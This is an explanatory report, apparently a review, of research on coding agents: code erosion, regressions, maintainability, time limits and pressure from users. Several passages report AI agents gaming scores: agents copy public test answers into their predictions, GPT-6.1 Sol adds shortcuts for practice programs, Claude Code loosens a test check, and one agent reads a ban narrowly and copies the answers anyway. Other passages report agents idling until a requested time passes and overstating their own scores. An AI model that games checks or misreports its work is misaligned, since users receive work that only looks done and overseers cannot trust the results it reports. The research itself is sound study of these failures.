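The best agent passed all tests at 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%). No agent completed any problem from the first checkpoint to the last. This standard is strict because an agent that doesn't repair a mistake at one checkpoint also fails every later one. The better agents got the main features working about two-thirds of the time, and failed most of the remaining checkpoints on error handling or on cases that the specification didn't spell out.

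Across the models, the pass rate on core tests fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, while the average cost of a checkpoint rose to 2.2 times its starting level. Neither trend shows that the agents' own code made later work harder, because later checkpoints may be more difficult in themselves and a bigger program takes more reading whatever its quality.

Clauday's *SlopCodeBench* summarises an earlier version of the benchmark, which tested 11 models on 20 problems and had a best score of 17.2%. The revised version uses a different set of problems, so its lower figure doesn't mean that agents got worse.

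GPT 5.5 is also no longer a leading model. It still ranks first on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, with one checkpoint fewer than in the paper, but the leaderboard doesn't list GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable. On LibraryDesignBench, a related benchmark of how well agents design libraries for other agents, Snorkel AI ranks Opus 5.5 first with a pass rate of 48.9%.

Reports from late 2026 suggest that some of the problem remains in newer models. Dobler (2026), in *KI-Agenten schreiben vorhandene Bibliotheksfunktionen neu*, reports that agents write better code on newer benchmarks, but that 73% to 100% of their solutions rebuild functions that existing libraries provide. According to Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy*, Horthy uses SlopCodeBench data and a failed experiment at his company, HumanLayer, to argue that unattended agents still make codebases unmaintainable.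 His company is built around that argument, so he isn't neutral.

### What the erosion score measures

Orlanski and colleagues also measured how messy the code became. Their first measure, structural erosion, uses cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through a function. It is roughly one plus the number of decisions, such as `if` statements and loops. Each function gets a mass:

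mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10.

Suppose a program has two functions. One has a complexity of 12 and 100 lines, so its mass is 12 × 10 = 120. The other has a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, so its mass is 4 × 5 = 20. Only the first is above the threshold, so erosion is 120/140, or about 0.86. If the agent splits the first function into two functions, each with a complexity of 6, erosion drops to 0.

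After the split, the program may do exactly what it did before and contain about as many decision points. Erosion is 0 whether the split improved the code or cut the function at an arbitrary point and made it harder to follow. A single added `if` can also push a function over the threshold, from a complexity of 10 to 11, and move its entire mass into the eroded share. Averaging over many programs smooths out such jumps, so the measure is better suited to comparing groups of programs than to judging one.

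The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average program began with 3.6 functions of complexity 10 or more and ended with 23.7, though some of that increase is due to the programs getting larger. In the `forge` problem, the main function Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with a handwritten loop, in which each of seven options had its own pair of nearly identical branches.

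Most programmers would dislike that function, but such code may not make the next agent more likely to fail. Erosion had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.018). Orlanski and colleagues tried nine variants of the erosion formula, with different thresholds and measures of size, and the strongest correlation was only −0.136. Higher erosion was associated with a slightly higher cost at the next checkpoint (0.167), but the number of lines predicted cost much better (0.502).

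### The comparison with human repositories

Orlanski and colleagues also computed both measures for 473 open-source Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks. In the latest version of each repository, verbosity averaged 0.19 and erosion 0.34, compared with 0.44 and 0.68 for agents across all checkpoints. Popularity made little difference. The best-known projects had slightly more erosion (0.37) than the hobby projects (0.33).

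Human code also deteriorates, but less often. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the repositories with enough history to measure. The paper reports that erosion grows about five times as fast per step in agents' code as in human code, but this comparison is shaky because the steps differ. An agent's step is a whole new specification, while a repository's step is the gap between two commits (saved changes) in a random sample of up to 30, which could be one small fix or a year of work.

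The difference in levels is harder to dismiss, though human developers didn't attempt the same 36 problems. The verbosity comparison is also tilted somewhat against agents, because the researchers wrote the list of wasteful patterns to catch habits they had seen in agents. Snorkel AI's leaderboard uses a different list and gives GPT 5.5 a verbosity of 0.27 instead of 0.32. A high score isn't always a sign of neglect. Hugging Face's popular `transformers` library scores 0.45, about the same as the agents, largely because it has a separate implementation for each family of AI models.

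### Asking for cleaner code

For their main results, Orlanski and colleagues told the agent only to solve the task and keep track of the libraries it used. They also tried two other prompts on three models. In the quality prompt, they told the agent to avoid very large functions, deep nesting, long chains of `if` and `else`, and single-use variables. In the planning prompt, they told it to plan before writing the code and to tidy it afterwards.

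| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | All tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | basic | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
| | quality | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% |
| | planning | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | basic | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
| | quality | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% |
| | planning | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | basic | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| | quality | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |
| | planning | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% |

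Both prompts made the code cleaner from the start. Some of that gain was almost guaranteed, because the quality prompt lists several of the faults that the two measures count. After the first checkpoint, the code usually got worse about as quickly as it had with the basic prompt. The exception was GPT 5.4 with the quality prompt, whose code improved between the first checkpoint and the last. The alternative prompts also raised costs by 12.1% on average.

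GPT 5.5 passed 11 fewer checkpoints with the quality prompt, even though the prompt cut erosion by half. If messy structure were the main reason agents failed later checkpoints, GPT 5.5 should have passed more. Each prompt was run only once, so chance could account for some of the loss. The prompt may also have done harm in other ways, for instance by discouraging "extra defensive checks", which could have made the agent fail some tests of error handling. The result still counts against the idea that cleaner code alone would keep an agent passing later checkpoints.

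### Regressions over months of real history

In SlopCodeBench, agents write new programs, whereas most developers work on existing ones. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 stretches of development from 68 real Python repositories, each covering 233 days and 71 commits on average. The agents start with the older version of the code and try to match the behaviour of the newer one.

Two agents work in up to 20 rounds. In each round, the first agent, the architect, looks at the tests that the code doesn't yet pass and writes at most five requirements. The second, the programmer, changes the code to meet them. The benchmark then runs the tests, and the next round starts from the changed code.

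To score a round, let *n* be the number of tests the code now passes, *n*₀ the number it passed at the start and *n*\* the number that the developers' newer version passes. Progress is

*a* = (*n* − *n*₀) / (*n*\* − *n*₀) if *n* ≥ *n*₀, and *a* = (*n* − *n*₀) / *n*₀ otherwise.

If the old code passes 100 tests and the newer version passes 150, an agent that reaches 130 gets a progress score of 0.6. An agent that breaks things and ends up passing only 90 gets −0.1. The overall score, EvoScore, is a weighted average over the rounds, in which round *i* has weight γ^*i*, so later rounds count for more when γ is above 1. For example, an agent that scores 0.8 and then 0.4 averages 0.6 when γ is 1, and so does an agent that scores 0.4 and then 0.8. When γ is 2, the first agent gets 0.53 and the second gets 0.67.

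Chen and colleagues tested 20 models. Within each company, newer models always scored higher than older ones, and the gains were larger for models released in 2026. Most models still broke a previously passing test in more than three quarters of the tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, avoided doing so in more than half.

That is a demanding standard, since an agent that broke something in just 5% of its rounds would complete 20 rounds without breaking anything only about 36% of the time. A regression counts even if the agent repairs it in the next round. The instructions also forbade both agents to run tests themselves, which is the main way a coding agent would normally notice a regression. The figures therefore probably overstate how often the same models would leave regressions in ordinary use.

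There is only weak evidence that the agents' own earlier work caused the regressions. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, which is close to an even split. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents dealt with the easy requirements first, then resorted to trial and error on the hard ones.

Chen and colleagues also compared the structure of the agents' code with that of the developers' code on tasks that the agents completed. All 20 models did worse than the developers on a maintainability index that penalises complexity, although 15 of them followed formatting conventions better. The agents also changed fewer lines, which Chen and colleagues read as a failure to invest in good structure. A simpler explanation is that the developers did work in those months that no test checks, and that the agents had no reason to do.

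### Swapping the author of the earlier code

In both benchmarks, an agent that fails a later task might have failed it on anyone's code. To isolate the effect, researchers need to give an agent the same task twice, once on human code and once on agent code. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, did this with a method they call CodeThread:

1. They took a task from an existing benchmark and deleted the bodies of the functions involved, leaving their names and inputs. One of these functions, from the astronomy library Astropy, combines two mathematical models.
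2. An agent wrote new bodies from a description of what each function should do.
3. They kept the case only if the new code passed the existing tests and did not already resolve the benchmark's original issue.
4. An agent then tried to resolve that issue, once starting from the original human code and once from the agent's version.

The table shows how the resolve rate changed, in percentage points, when the agent started from agent-written code. It covers the 406 tasks that every model could attempt.

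| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

In 12 of the 16 combinations, agents did worse on agent code than on human code, by up to 13.1 points. In the other four they did as well or better. Individual results on the two small benchmarks mean little, since every difference in the Multilingual row is a difference of one task, as is Claude's gain on FeatBench. GPT-5's near-zero differences on Verified and Pro are more informative, because they suggest that the drop isn't the same for every model. In the full results, which include tasks that only some of the models could attempt, agents resolved 53.2% of issues on human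 code and 48.1% on agent code.

The average loss ranged from about 4 points for bug fixes to about 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

Patel and colleagues then examined the cases in which only one of the two attempts succeeded. They compared the agent's functions with the human ones on four standard measures of complexity and length, but none of the differences predicted which attempt would succeed. The best predictor in the inherited code was a change in how it checked inputs or handled errors, such as returning an empty value where the human version reported an error. When the agent's code contained such a change, the odds that only the attempt on human code would succeed were 1.83 times as high.

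Code with such a difference can pass every existing test and still cause trouble when a later change relies on the original behaviour. But these differences account for only part of the gap. A second language model attributed 54 of the 262 failures on agent code (about 21%) to a difference in behaviour that the agent had introduced earlier. The researchers could not identify the causes of most of the rest.

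Two features of the design may have made agent code look worse than it is. The third step removes every case in which the agent's rewrite happened to resolve the later issue too, though resolving it early would count in the agent's favour on a real project. The models may also have memorised the human code and the developers' fixes, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified, which would help an agent most when it builds on that human code.

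### When the inherited code still works

CodeThread starts from agent code that passes its tests, but agents often leave code that doesn't. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* covers both cases with SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 sequences, each with three real maintenance tasks, from 50 Python repositories. An agent attempts the second and third tasks twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own. The researchers tested five coding systems and two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and collected 1,996 pairs of attempts.

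Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own changes. All ten combinations of system and model did worse, and the average loss grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. Chance differences between runs don't explain the loss, because on the first task, where both attempts start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction.

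If success also requires passing every test from the earlier tasks, the loss is 14.0 points. Much of the extra loss follows from this stricter definition, because in 68% of the pairs the agent's code was already failing earlier tests before the new task began. The agent could succeed in those pairs only by fixing faults it hadn't been asked to fix, and it passed every test in 1.9% of those pairs.

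Most of these faults probably came from features that the agents had never got right, rather than from regressions. Agents solved only about half of the first tasks or fewer. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task.

In one example, from a library that reads patches (files describing changes to code), an agent's first mistake led to a second. Its first task was to read a patch from a piece of text. The agent split the text into lines and lost the line endings, which broke the feature. The next task was to accept text in a second place. The agent found its earlier code, copied the logic and failed again. It solved the second task when it started from the developers' code instead.

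In the remaining third of the pairs, where the agent's code passed all earlier tests, agents succeeded 56.6% of the time on their own code and 54.3% on the developers' code. After the researchers removed the few tasks that the earlier changes had already solved or that they couldn't check, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). This supports the reported result that building on their own code didn't measurably disadvantage agents once that code worked.

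That result needs qualification, though, because the figure counts an attempt as successful only if the new task and all the earlier tests pass. On the new task alone, agents did 1.1 points worse on their own code, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6, so building on their own code may still hurt modestly. The pairs with working code come from sequences where the agent had already done well, which are probably easier. The changes were also small, so a bad design had little chance to do harm. The developers' own fixes had a median of 17 lines, in repositories with a median of about 1,700.

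### Messy structure or broken behaviour

These experiments suggest that later tasks fail more because of bugs in the inherited code than because of its structure. In SWE-Maintain, the measurable loss was in cases where the inherited code already failed tests. Structure predicted very little wherever researchers measured it. Erosion was almost unrelated to success at the next checkpoint, and standard complexity measures didn't explain the gap that Patel and colleagues found.

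*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* also tested whether code structure mattered in the cases where the agent's earlier code worked. Six properties of the earlier change, including its size and complexity, did not predict when it would interfere with the next task. The change interfered in only 36 cases, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect. Simpler code was associated with more cases in which only the attempt on the agent's own code succeeded, which is weak evidence in favour of clean structure.

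CodeThread is the hardest result to reconcile with this account, because its agent code passed the existing tests but still lowered scores by about five points. This may be partly because the tests don't cover everything a function does. In a similar case in SWE-Maintain, an agent had to make a scheduling library run on Python 3, which had dropped a function that the library used. The developers defined a replacement once for the whole file, but the agent changed only the places that its task touched. Its code passed the tests for that task and the next. By the third task, newer code in the same file relied on the missing function, and 8 of 10 tests failed.

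The two studies also differ in ways that could explain their conflicting results. CodeThread used larger projects and older models. Its follow-up tasks always involved the functions the agent had rewritten, while more than a quarter of the later tasks in SWE-Maintain were unrelated to the earlier ones. Nobody has yet run both designs on the same projects and models, so it isn't clear which difference is responsible.

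If broken behaviour causes most of the damage, a team's first precaution should be to run all the existing tests after every change an agent makes. Agents in SWE-Maintain couldn't do this because the tests were hidden, so the damage should be smaller in a project with a good test suite, though any code without tests would still be at risk.

Messy code can still cause harm that these experiments may have missed. In all four sets, the next developer was an agent, which can read a 240-line function in seconds. A person may have much more trouble with it, and only trials in which people extend AI-assisted code can measure that. The sequences in SWE-Maintain were also short, and some structural faults take longer to show. For instance, the billing team's duplicated tax calculation will do no harm until someone updates one copy and misses the other, possibly months later.

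## Experiments on time limits for agents

A team with a release date has to decide how long to let an agent work and what to tell it about its time limit. These decisions can have separate effects, because some agents stop hours before the limit while others are still working when time runs out.

The most detailed evidence comes from OWE-Bench, a benchmark that Cole and colleagues published in November 2026. Its 26 tasks cover software, physical engineering, machine learning and scientific computing, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. One task is to speed up MicroPython, a version of Python for small devices. Another is to design an electric aircraft that must complete a series of simulated flights.

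Each agent starts with a working solution, along with documentation and usually some example cases for testing. The benchmark grades the final submission on hidden cases. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 is an estimate of the best achievable result. There is no pass mark, so the agent has to decide when to stop. Fourteen models each attempted every task eight times. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, at 54.6, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 44.2.

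### What a longer stated limit changes

Claude Opus 5.5 gained 14.3 points on the aircraft task when the stated limit was eight hours instead of four (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 20.7). This estimate comes from 48 runs with the longer limit and 96 with the shorter one. The researchers interleaved the two kinds of run so that a temporary problem with the model's service would have affected both.

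The harness enforced the stated limit, but Opus always submitted before the cut-off, so the gain came from the time limit given in the instructions. Of the 48 runs with an eight-hour limit, 38 finished within four hours. The other ten took longer, so some of the gain may come from extra time that the shorter limit would not have allowed.

The run records suggest that Opus left less time between tests to improve the design when the stated time limit was shorter. The task allows twelve test flights, and Opus used all twelve in every run. The twelfth flight came after a median of 79 minutes under the eight-hour limit and 51 minutes under the four-hour limit. Opus typically submitted 15 to 20 minutes after that flight, often with hours to spare.

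On four other tasks, Opus read its deadline in the first step or two and stopped once it judged that too little time remained. In one run it stopped with about 23 minutes left because there was "not enough time for another change plus a full validation run".

Longer limits also helped Opus in two tests. Its forecasts of storm-surge water levels scored 7.1 points higher with an eight-hour limit than with a four-hour one. When the researchers doubled the eight-hour limit for the aircraft design, Opus gained a further 10.8 points and its average working time rose from 2.5 hours to 8.9. The 10.8-point gain is less certain, because its interval runs from 2.1 to 19.3 points and the two sets of runs took place three days apart.

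On the aircraft task, GLM-5.3 worked for only about 1.6 hours whether the limit was eight hours or sixteen, and it flew its twelve test flights at the same pace. Its score did not change either, but this is weaker evidence that the longer limit had no effect. GLM-5.3's average result was below that of the starting design, and a model that rarely improves on its starting point has little chance to show a benefit from extra time.

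Austin advised managers to give developers tighter deadlines than the ones they use for planning. For a model like Opus on open-ended engineering work, stating a tight limit would probably lower quality for no benefit. Cole and colleagues always enforced the limit they stated, so it is less clear whether a team could state eight hours and then stop the agent at four.

### Rankings at different limits

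Cole and colleagues also ran six models on every task at seven shorter limits. The shortest was 1/128 of the full limit, which is less than four minutes for an eight-hour task. The table shows average scores at some of these limits.

| Model | 1/128 | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9 | 9.0 | 22.1 | 34.1 | 43.5 | 54.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 31.6 | 41.6 |
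| GPT-6 Astra | 8.1 | 14.7 | 27.6 | 32.3 | 38.6 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.7 | 14.7 | 26.6 | 32.1 | 37.2 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.1 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 11.8 |

Astra led Fable by 5 to 7 points at every time limit up to an eighth of the full limit. They were about level at a quarter of the full limit, and Fable led by 10 points at the full limit. Opus trailed both GPT models at every limit except the full one, where it drew level with them. A team that chose its agent from the full-limit scores could therefore pick the wrong one for a one-hour job.

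The two GPT models kept working until almost any limit ran out, and they ran slow commands in the background while they did something else. Fable used 82% to 88% of the time limit, and Opus used 60% to 75%. At the longer limits, the Claude models spent about half their time waiting for commands to finish. Each doubling of the limit added roughly 5 points for the GPT models, at short and long limits alike. For the Claude models, the gain per doubling grew from about 2 points at the shortest limits to about 10 at the longest.

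The harness more often has to stop agents that work up to the time limit. It stopped 90% of Astra's runs at the shortest limit and 14% at half the full limit, compared with 1% and 0% of Opus's. This does little harm here because the benchmark grades whatever the agent has saved. In a shared repository, however, stopping an agent halfway through an edit could leave code that doesn't run.

A team could also split its time across several short attempts instead of making one long one. Cole and colleagues tested this with Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol on five tasks, comparing one full-length run with the better of two half-length runs, chosen by their results on the provided cases. The full-length run scored 5.7 points higher. A single half-length run scored 9.7 points lower than a full-length run on average, and choosing the better of two recovered only 4.0 of those points.

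In Mäntylä and Itkonen's experiment, by contrast, several hurried testers together found far more defects for the same total effort. The results probably differ because testers can combine their lists of defects, while a team can submit only one aircraft design.

Agents gained less from extra time towards the end of a run. On two of the tasks, designing concrete buildings and arranging a program's functions in memory, agents given the full time limit gained about 9 points on the hidden cases in the second quarter of the run, but only 2 in the final quarter. On the aircraft task, some agents kept working after they had produced their best design and submitted a worse one.

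### Whether agents know when the work is good enough

An agent that chooses when to stop needs some idea of how good its work is. To test how reliably the provided cases measure this, Cole and colleagues scored the final submissions for 21 tasks on both the provided and the hidden cases. Submissions scored an average of 18 points higher on the provided cases, a difference the researchers call the deployment gap.

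Part of the gap comes from two tasks that deliberately use example data from different machines or regions than the hidden data. Without them, the gap is 12 points. But the gap was also large in software, where about one submission in seven passed every check on the provided cases and scored zero on the hidden ones. On the MicroPython task, for instance, GPT-6.1 Sol added shortcuts for the practice programs instead of speeding up the core interpreter. These runs had the full time limit, so a short deadline can't be the main cause.

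The researchers then gave each model the log of its own finished run and asked it to predict the hidden score. All fourteen models overestimated it, by an average of 21 points. They did expect lower scores on the hidden cases, but by only 5.5 points. In half the runs, the agent had named a risk that its solution wouldn't work on new cases, yet the forecasts for those runs were just as inflated.

A forecast made from a log, without tools, may differ from the agent's judgement when it submits. But estimates agents made while still working were 25 points too high, so asking afterwards doesn't fully explain the optimism.

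The provided cases were more useful for identifying the best version. Picking the attempt that scored highest on them, out of eight, achieved about half the improvement that always picking the best attempt would have. A test score can therefore help a team choose between two versions even when it greatly overstates how well either will work for customers.

To test whether more checking would help, Cole and colleagues took 192 finished submissions from the building and memory tasks and gave each to a new run of the same model for one more hour, once with a neutral instruction and once with an instruction to validate. Under the validation instruction, the agent was to compare every change with the current version on the provided cases, and to resubmit the original if nothing did better.

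Agents with the validation instruction resubmitted the original unchanged in 18% of runs, compared with 3% under the neutral instruction. The average hidden score barely differed (−0.1 points, interval −1.8 to 1.7). The extra caution prevented few mistakes and also prevented some improvements. Agents made the submission worse in 23% of runs instead of 25%, and improved it in 35% instead of 54%.

The instruction didn't help because the agents were checking against the same limited cases. In 80 of the 92 runs that ended with a worse submission, the score on the provided cases had stayed the same or risen. The agent in the billing example could have run its dollar tests ten times without finding a fault in the euro credit notes. New kinds of tests would probably help more than repeated checks, although this experiment covered only two tasks and two models.

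### Asking for a fixed amount of work

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work for a full period, such as 20 minutes, instead of giving them a maximum time, and measured whether they did. They took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, removed the original time limits, and ran each task at three requested durations, each usually four times the previous one. The requested durations ranged from one minute to 60 hours. Agents could stop early, and a hidden cut-off ended a run only at twice the longest duration requested for that task.

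| Agent | Runs within 5% of the request | Typical error | Increase in working time for a request 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 1.18× | 12.1× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 1.77× | 5.0× |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 2.86× | 1.9× |

A typical error of 2× would mean working for twice or half the requested time. Fable worked for a median of 1.8 times the requested time on the shortest request for each task, and 0.3 times on the longest. Most of the difference between Fable and Astra remained when the researchers swapped the two harnesses on a smaller set of tasks, so it comes mainly from the models.

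Fable's working time depended mostly on its own estimate of what the task needed. The requested time had much more effect on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On one optimisation task, requests of 10, 40 and 150 minutes led to 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes of work. The tasks in OWE-Bench are also open-ended, which may explain why the Claude models tested there adjusted to their time limits so consistently.

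Agents that ran for the requested time didn't always work for all of it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify the transcripts of 158 Astra runs. In 14, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command that only waited. In another 74, it re-checked earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. Fable was once asked to spend 75 seconds on a quiz question. It answered within about 20 seconds, then kept checking the clock until the time had passed.

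The instruction encourages this, because an agent that has finished can obey it only by waiting or finding more to do. A team therefore can't use an agent's running time to measure its effort.

More time usually didn't raise the score either. The score was the same at the longest and shortest time requests on nearly two-thirds of tasks, and higher at the longest on only about a quarter. Many of these tasks are exam questions or jobs that the agent either passes or fails, so more time can add little once the agent has an answer. Cole and colleagues chose tasks on which leading agents still had plenty of room to improve, which probably explains why every doubling of time helped there. Most software projects contain both kinds of work, and a longer limit is more likely to help with making a program faster than with fixing a clearly described bug.

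Agents also tended to overestimate how long a task would take when they had no time limit. The median forecast was 15 minutes for each of the three agents, but the median run took 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. People, by contrast, tend to underestimate how long their own work will take. An agent that overestimates the time needed for its next change could stop too soon. That would fit the early stops by Opus, but neither study tested the link.

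Language models have no internal clock, so they judge time from timestamps and other clues in the conversation. Sol could usually estimate the length of a finished run to within 7%, but when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed those clues, its estimates were typically off by a factor of more than five. A countdown helped the negotiating agents tested by Sehgal and colleagues, possibly because they had no clock. Coding agents should have less trouble because they can usually run a command to check the time.

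### Unfinished work and worse work

A hard cut-off can lower an average score even if it doesn't harm the work that agents finish. In *Executable but Unfaithful*, for example, three coding agents, all using the model DeepSeek-v4-pro, had to complete tests by writing mocks, which are simulated versions of parts of a program, such as a payment service. With a limit of 600 seconds instead of 60, their average pass rate rose from about 10% or less to 92.4% for Java and 91.4% for Python.

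The harness saved a version only after it had passed all its tests. At the cut-off, it returned the latest saved version, or nothing if there wasn't one. The pass rate at 60 seconds was therefore low mostly because agents had nothing to submit. In the main experiment, which allowed 300 seconds, over 99% of the tests that agents delivered passed.

*Executable but Unfaithful* also measured how closely the mocks matched those in the reference tests, and extra time didn't improve the match. When the limit rose from 300 to 600 seconds, the average score for the checks on how the program used each mock fell from 62.4 to 58.7 out of 100 for Java and from 44.6 to 44.1 for Python. The longer limit may have let agents finish harder tests, which could hide a small improvement on the others.

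More time doesn't necessarily produce a better test. In one repair, the reference test required exactly two calls to a function. Claude Code wrote a check for one call and, when that failed, loosened it to "at least once". The loosened check passed, but it could no longer detect an unwanted third call.

*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) comes closer to measuring only the quality of finished work. Ten open-weight models had 4, 10 or 20 minutes to build a prediction program from a table of data, for example one that predicts which bank customers will leave. A model's result for each time limit was the median of its first five successful runs, so runs without a valid answer didn't count.

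In 23 of 40 combinations of model and task, the result never got worse as the time limit grew. If time made no difference, that should happen in only about one combination in six, because three results can fall in six orders. The finished work therefore seems to have been better under the longer limits. But the extra time may not be the reason, because the instructions also changed with the limit, and at 20 minutes they focused on a particular modelling tool.

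In OWE-Bench's five-task test, halving the time limit affected the two models differently. GPT-6.1 Sol used nearly all of its time in most half-length runs, so the shorter limit took away time it would have used. Opus never ran out of time, but it planned less work under the shorter limit and therefore did less, and its score also fell, by about 11 points.

### Comparison with people in a hurry

People under time pressure usually get more done per hour but do poorer work, a version of the speed-accuracy trade-off. To see whether agents do the same, researchers can compare the work at the end of a short run with the work after the same amount of time in a long one. This is fairer than comparing only final scores, because the long runs had more time.

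Cole and colleagues compared the final submissions of half-length runs with the work full-length runs had produced by their halfway point, using the building and memory tasks. The half-length runs scored about 1 point lower, with an interval from 4 points lower to 2 points higher. The shorter limit therefore didn't clearly make agents faster or more careless. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, and it covers only two tasks.

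By contrast, the students in the experiment by Mäntylä and colleagues found more defects per hour when a bonus rewarded speed. When agents or students did worse, most of the loss seems to have come from spending less time.

In the aircraft task, Opus's behavior looked more like human haste. Under the shorter limit, it went through the same twelve test flights in about two-thirds of the time and produced a worse design. When tests are scarce, an agent that hurries may use them up before it has learned enough from each one. A software team could face the same problem if its agent can use a realistic test system only a few times a day.

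### A deadline shared with other people

In all these experiments, an agent works alone from a fixed description and is graded at the end. No human can answer questions or change a requirement partway through. Nobody has to review or maintain the code either, so a messy shortcut that passes the hidden test cases carries no penalty.

This makes long runs look better than they might on a real project. If the billing team's agent had worked until Thursday evening, its code might have scored higher on a hidden test, but the reviewer would have had only Friday to read it. If the extra hours had also added 600 lines, a reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would have needed three more hours to read them carefully. An agent that stopped on Wednesday with slightly worse code could have been more useful to that team, because someone would have had time to notice the missing invoices.

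## Experiments on pressure from users and goals

Users can put pressure on an agent without mentioning time, for instance by repeatedly rejecting its results. A goal that the agent can't reach within the rules creates a similar problem. In either case, the quickest way to deliver what the user asked for may be to game the score, which means raising a measured result with a shortcut that skips the intended work.

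### A user who keeps asking for a higher score

In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied repeated demands using AgentPressureBench, a set of 34 machine-learning tasks adapted mostly from public competitions. In one task, the agent writes a program that learns from houses with known prices and predicts the prices of other houses.

Each task has three sets of data. The program learns from the training set. The public set measures progress, and its correct answers are in the agent's working folder. The private set stays hidden and measures how well the program handles new cases. After each round, an automated user reports the public score and asks for a better one, for up to 30 rounds. The user never sets a deadline, so the pressure is to raise the score, which may affect agents differently from pressure to finish on time.

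An agent can get a perfect public score by copying the public answers into its predictions, but this doesn't raise its private score. In a pilot study with census records, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 used the public answers as a shortcut in all ten runs. Their programs scored 100% on the public set and about 81% on the private one.

In the full benchmark, 13 agents attempted each of the 34 tasks three times. They took at least one shortcut in 403 of the 1,326 runs (30%), and every task had at least one such run. Only the agent running Llama 3.3 70B never took a shortcut. The rate was 97.1% for GPT-5.4 and 64.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Chen, Lau and colleagues.

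GPT models mostly copied the answers, while Claude models mostly added them to the training data. Adding them to the training data isn't always cheating, because more examples could make the program slightly better on new cases, and the default instructions didn't tell the agents to leave the public answers alone. But it makes the public score useless as a measure of progress, because the program was trained on the answers. The count of 403 therefore includes some work that a user might have accepted if the agent had explained it.

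Agents that did better on the private data also took shortcuts more often. The rank correlation was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after thirty, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is weak evidence that capability itself causes the behaviour, because the sample was only 13 models from four families. Llama models rarely or never took the shortcut, perhaps because they didn't find it. Companies also train their models differently, and the GPT models took shortcuts more than twice as often as the Claude models (61.0% against 27.3%).

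### Stronger pressure and clearer rules

The user in the main experiment was insistent. To test other tones, Chen, Lau and colleagues ran four GPT and Claude agents once each on three of the tasks, for 12 runs per tone.

| Tone | Example | Shortcut by round 5 | Average round of first shortcut | Private performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | "Nice improvement." | 3 of 12 | 19.67 | 0.92 |
| Firm | "Better, but keep going." | 7 of 12 | 8.17 | 0.44 |
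| Insistent | "This still is not enough!!!" | 9 of 12 | 4.08 | 0.33 |
| Abusive | swearing | 5 of 12 | 12.17 | 0.31 |

The last column is a relative ranking from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). When the user was insistent rather than mild, agents took their first shortcut more than 15 rounds earlier, and their programs did worse on new cases. One reason may be that agents often stopped soon after reaching a perfect public score, so they had little time to improve the method.

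The messages differed in what they asked for as well as in tone. The mild user asked for "another clean improvement", which an agent could read as a request for honest work. The insistent user demanded "a clear score jump", which draws attention to the number. The experiment can't separate the effect of the pressure from that of these hints. With only 12 runs, the later shortcuts with an abusive user could easily be due to chance.

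Clearer rules had a larger effect than a milder tone. With the insistent user and no rule, agents took the shortcut in all 12 runs. When the prompt described the public answers as part of a held-out test, they still took it in 9. An explicit ban on using the answers for training, tuning or prediction reduced this to 1 run in 12.

The weaker reminder could be read narrowly. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 reread the reminder, decided not to train on the answers, and then copied them into its predictions. It got a perfect public score and a private score of 0.01.

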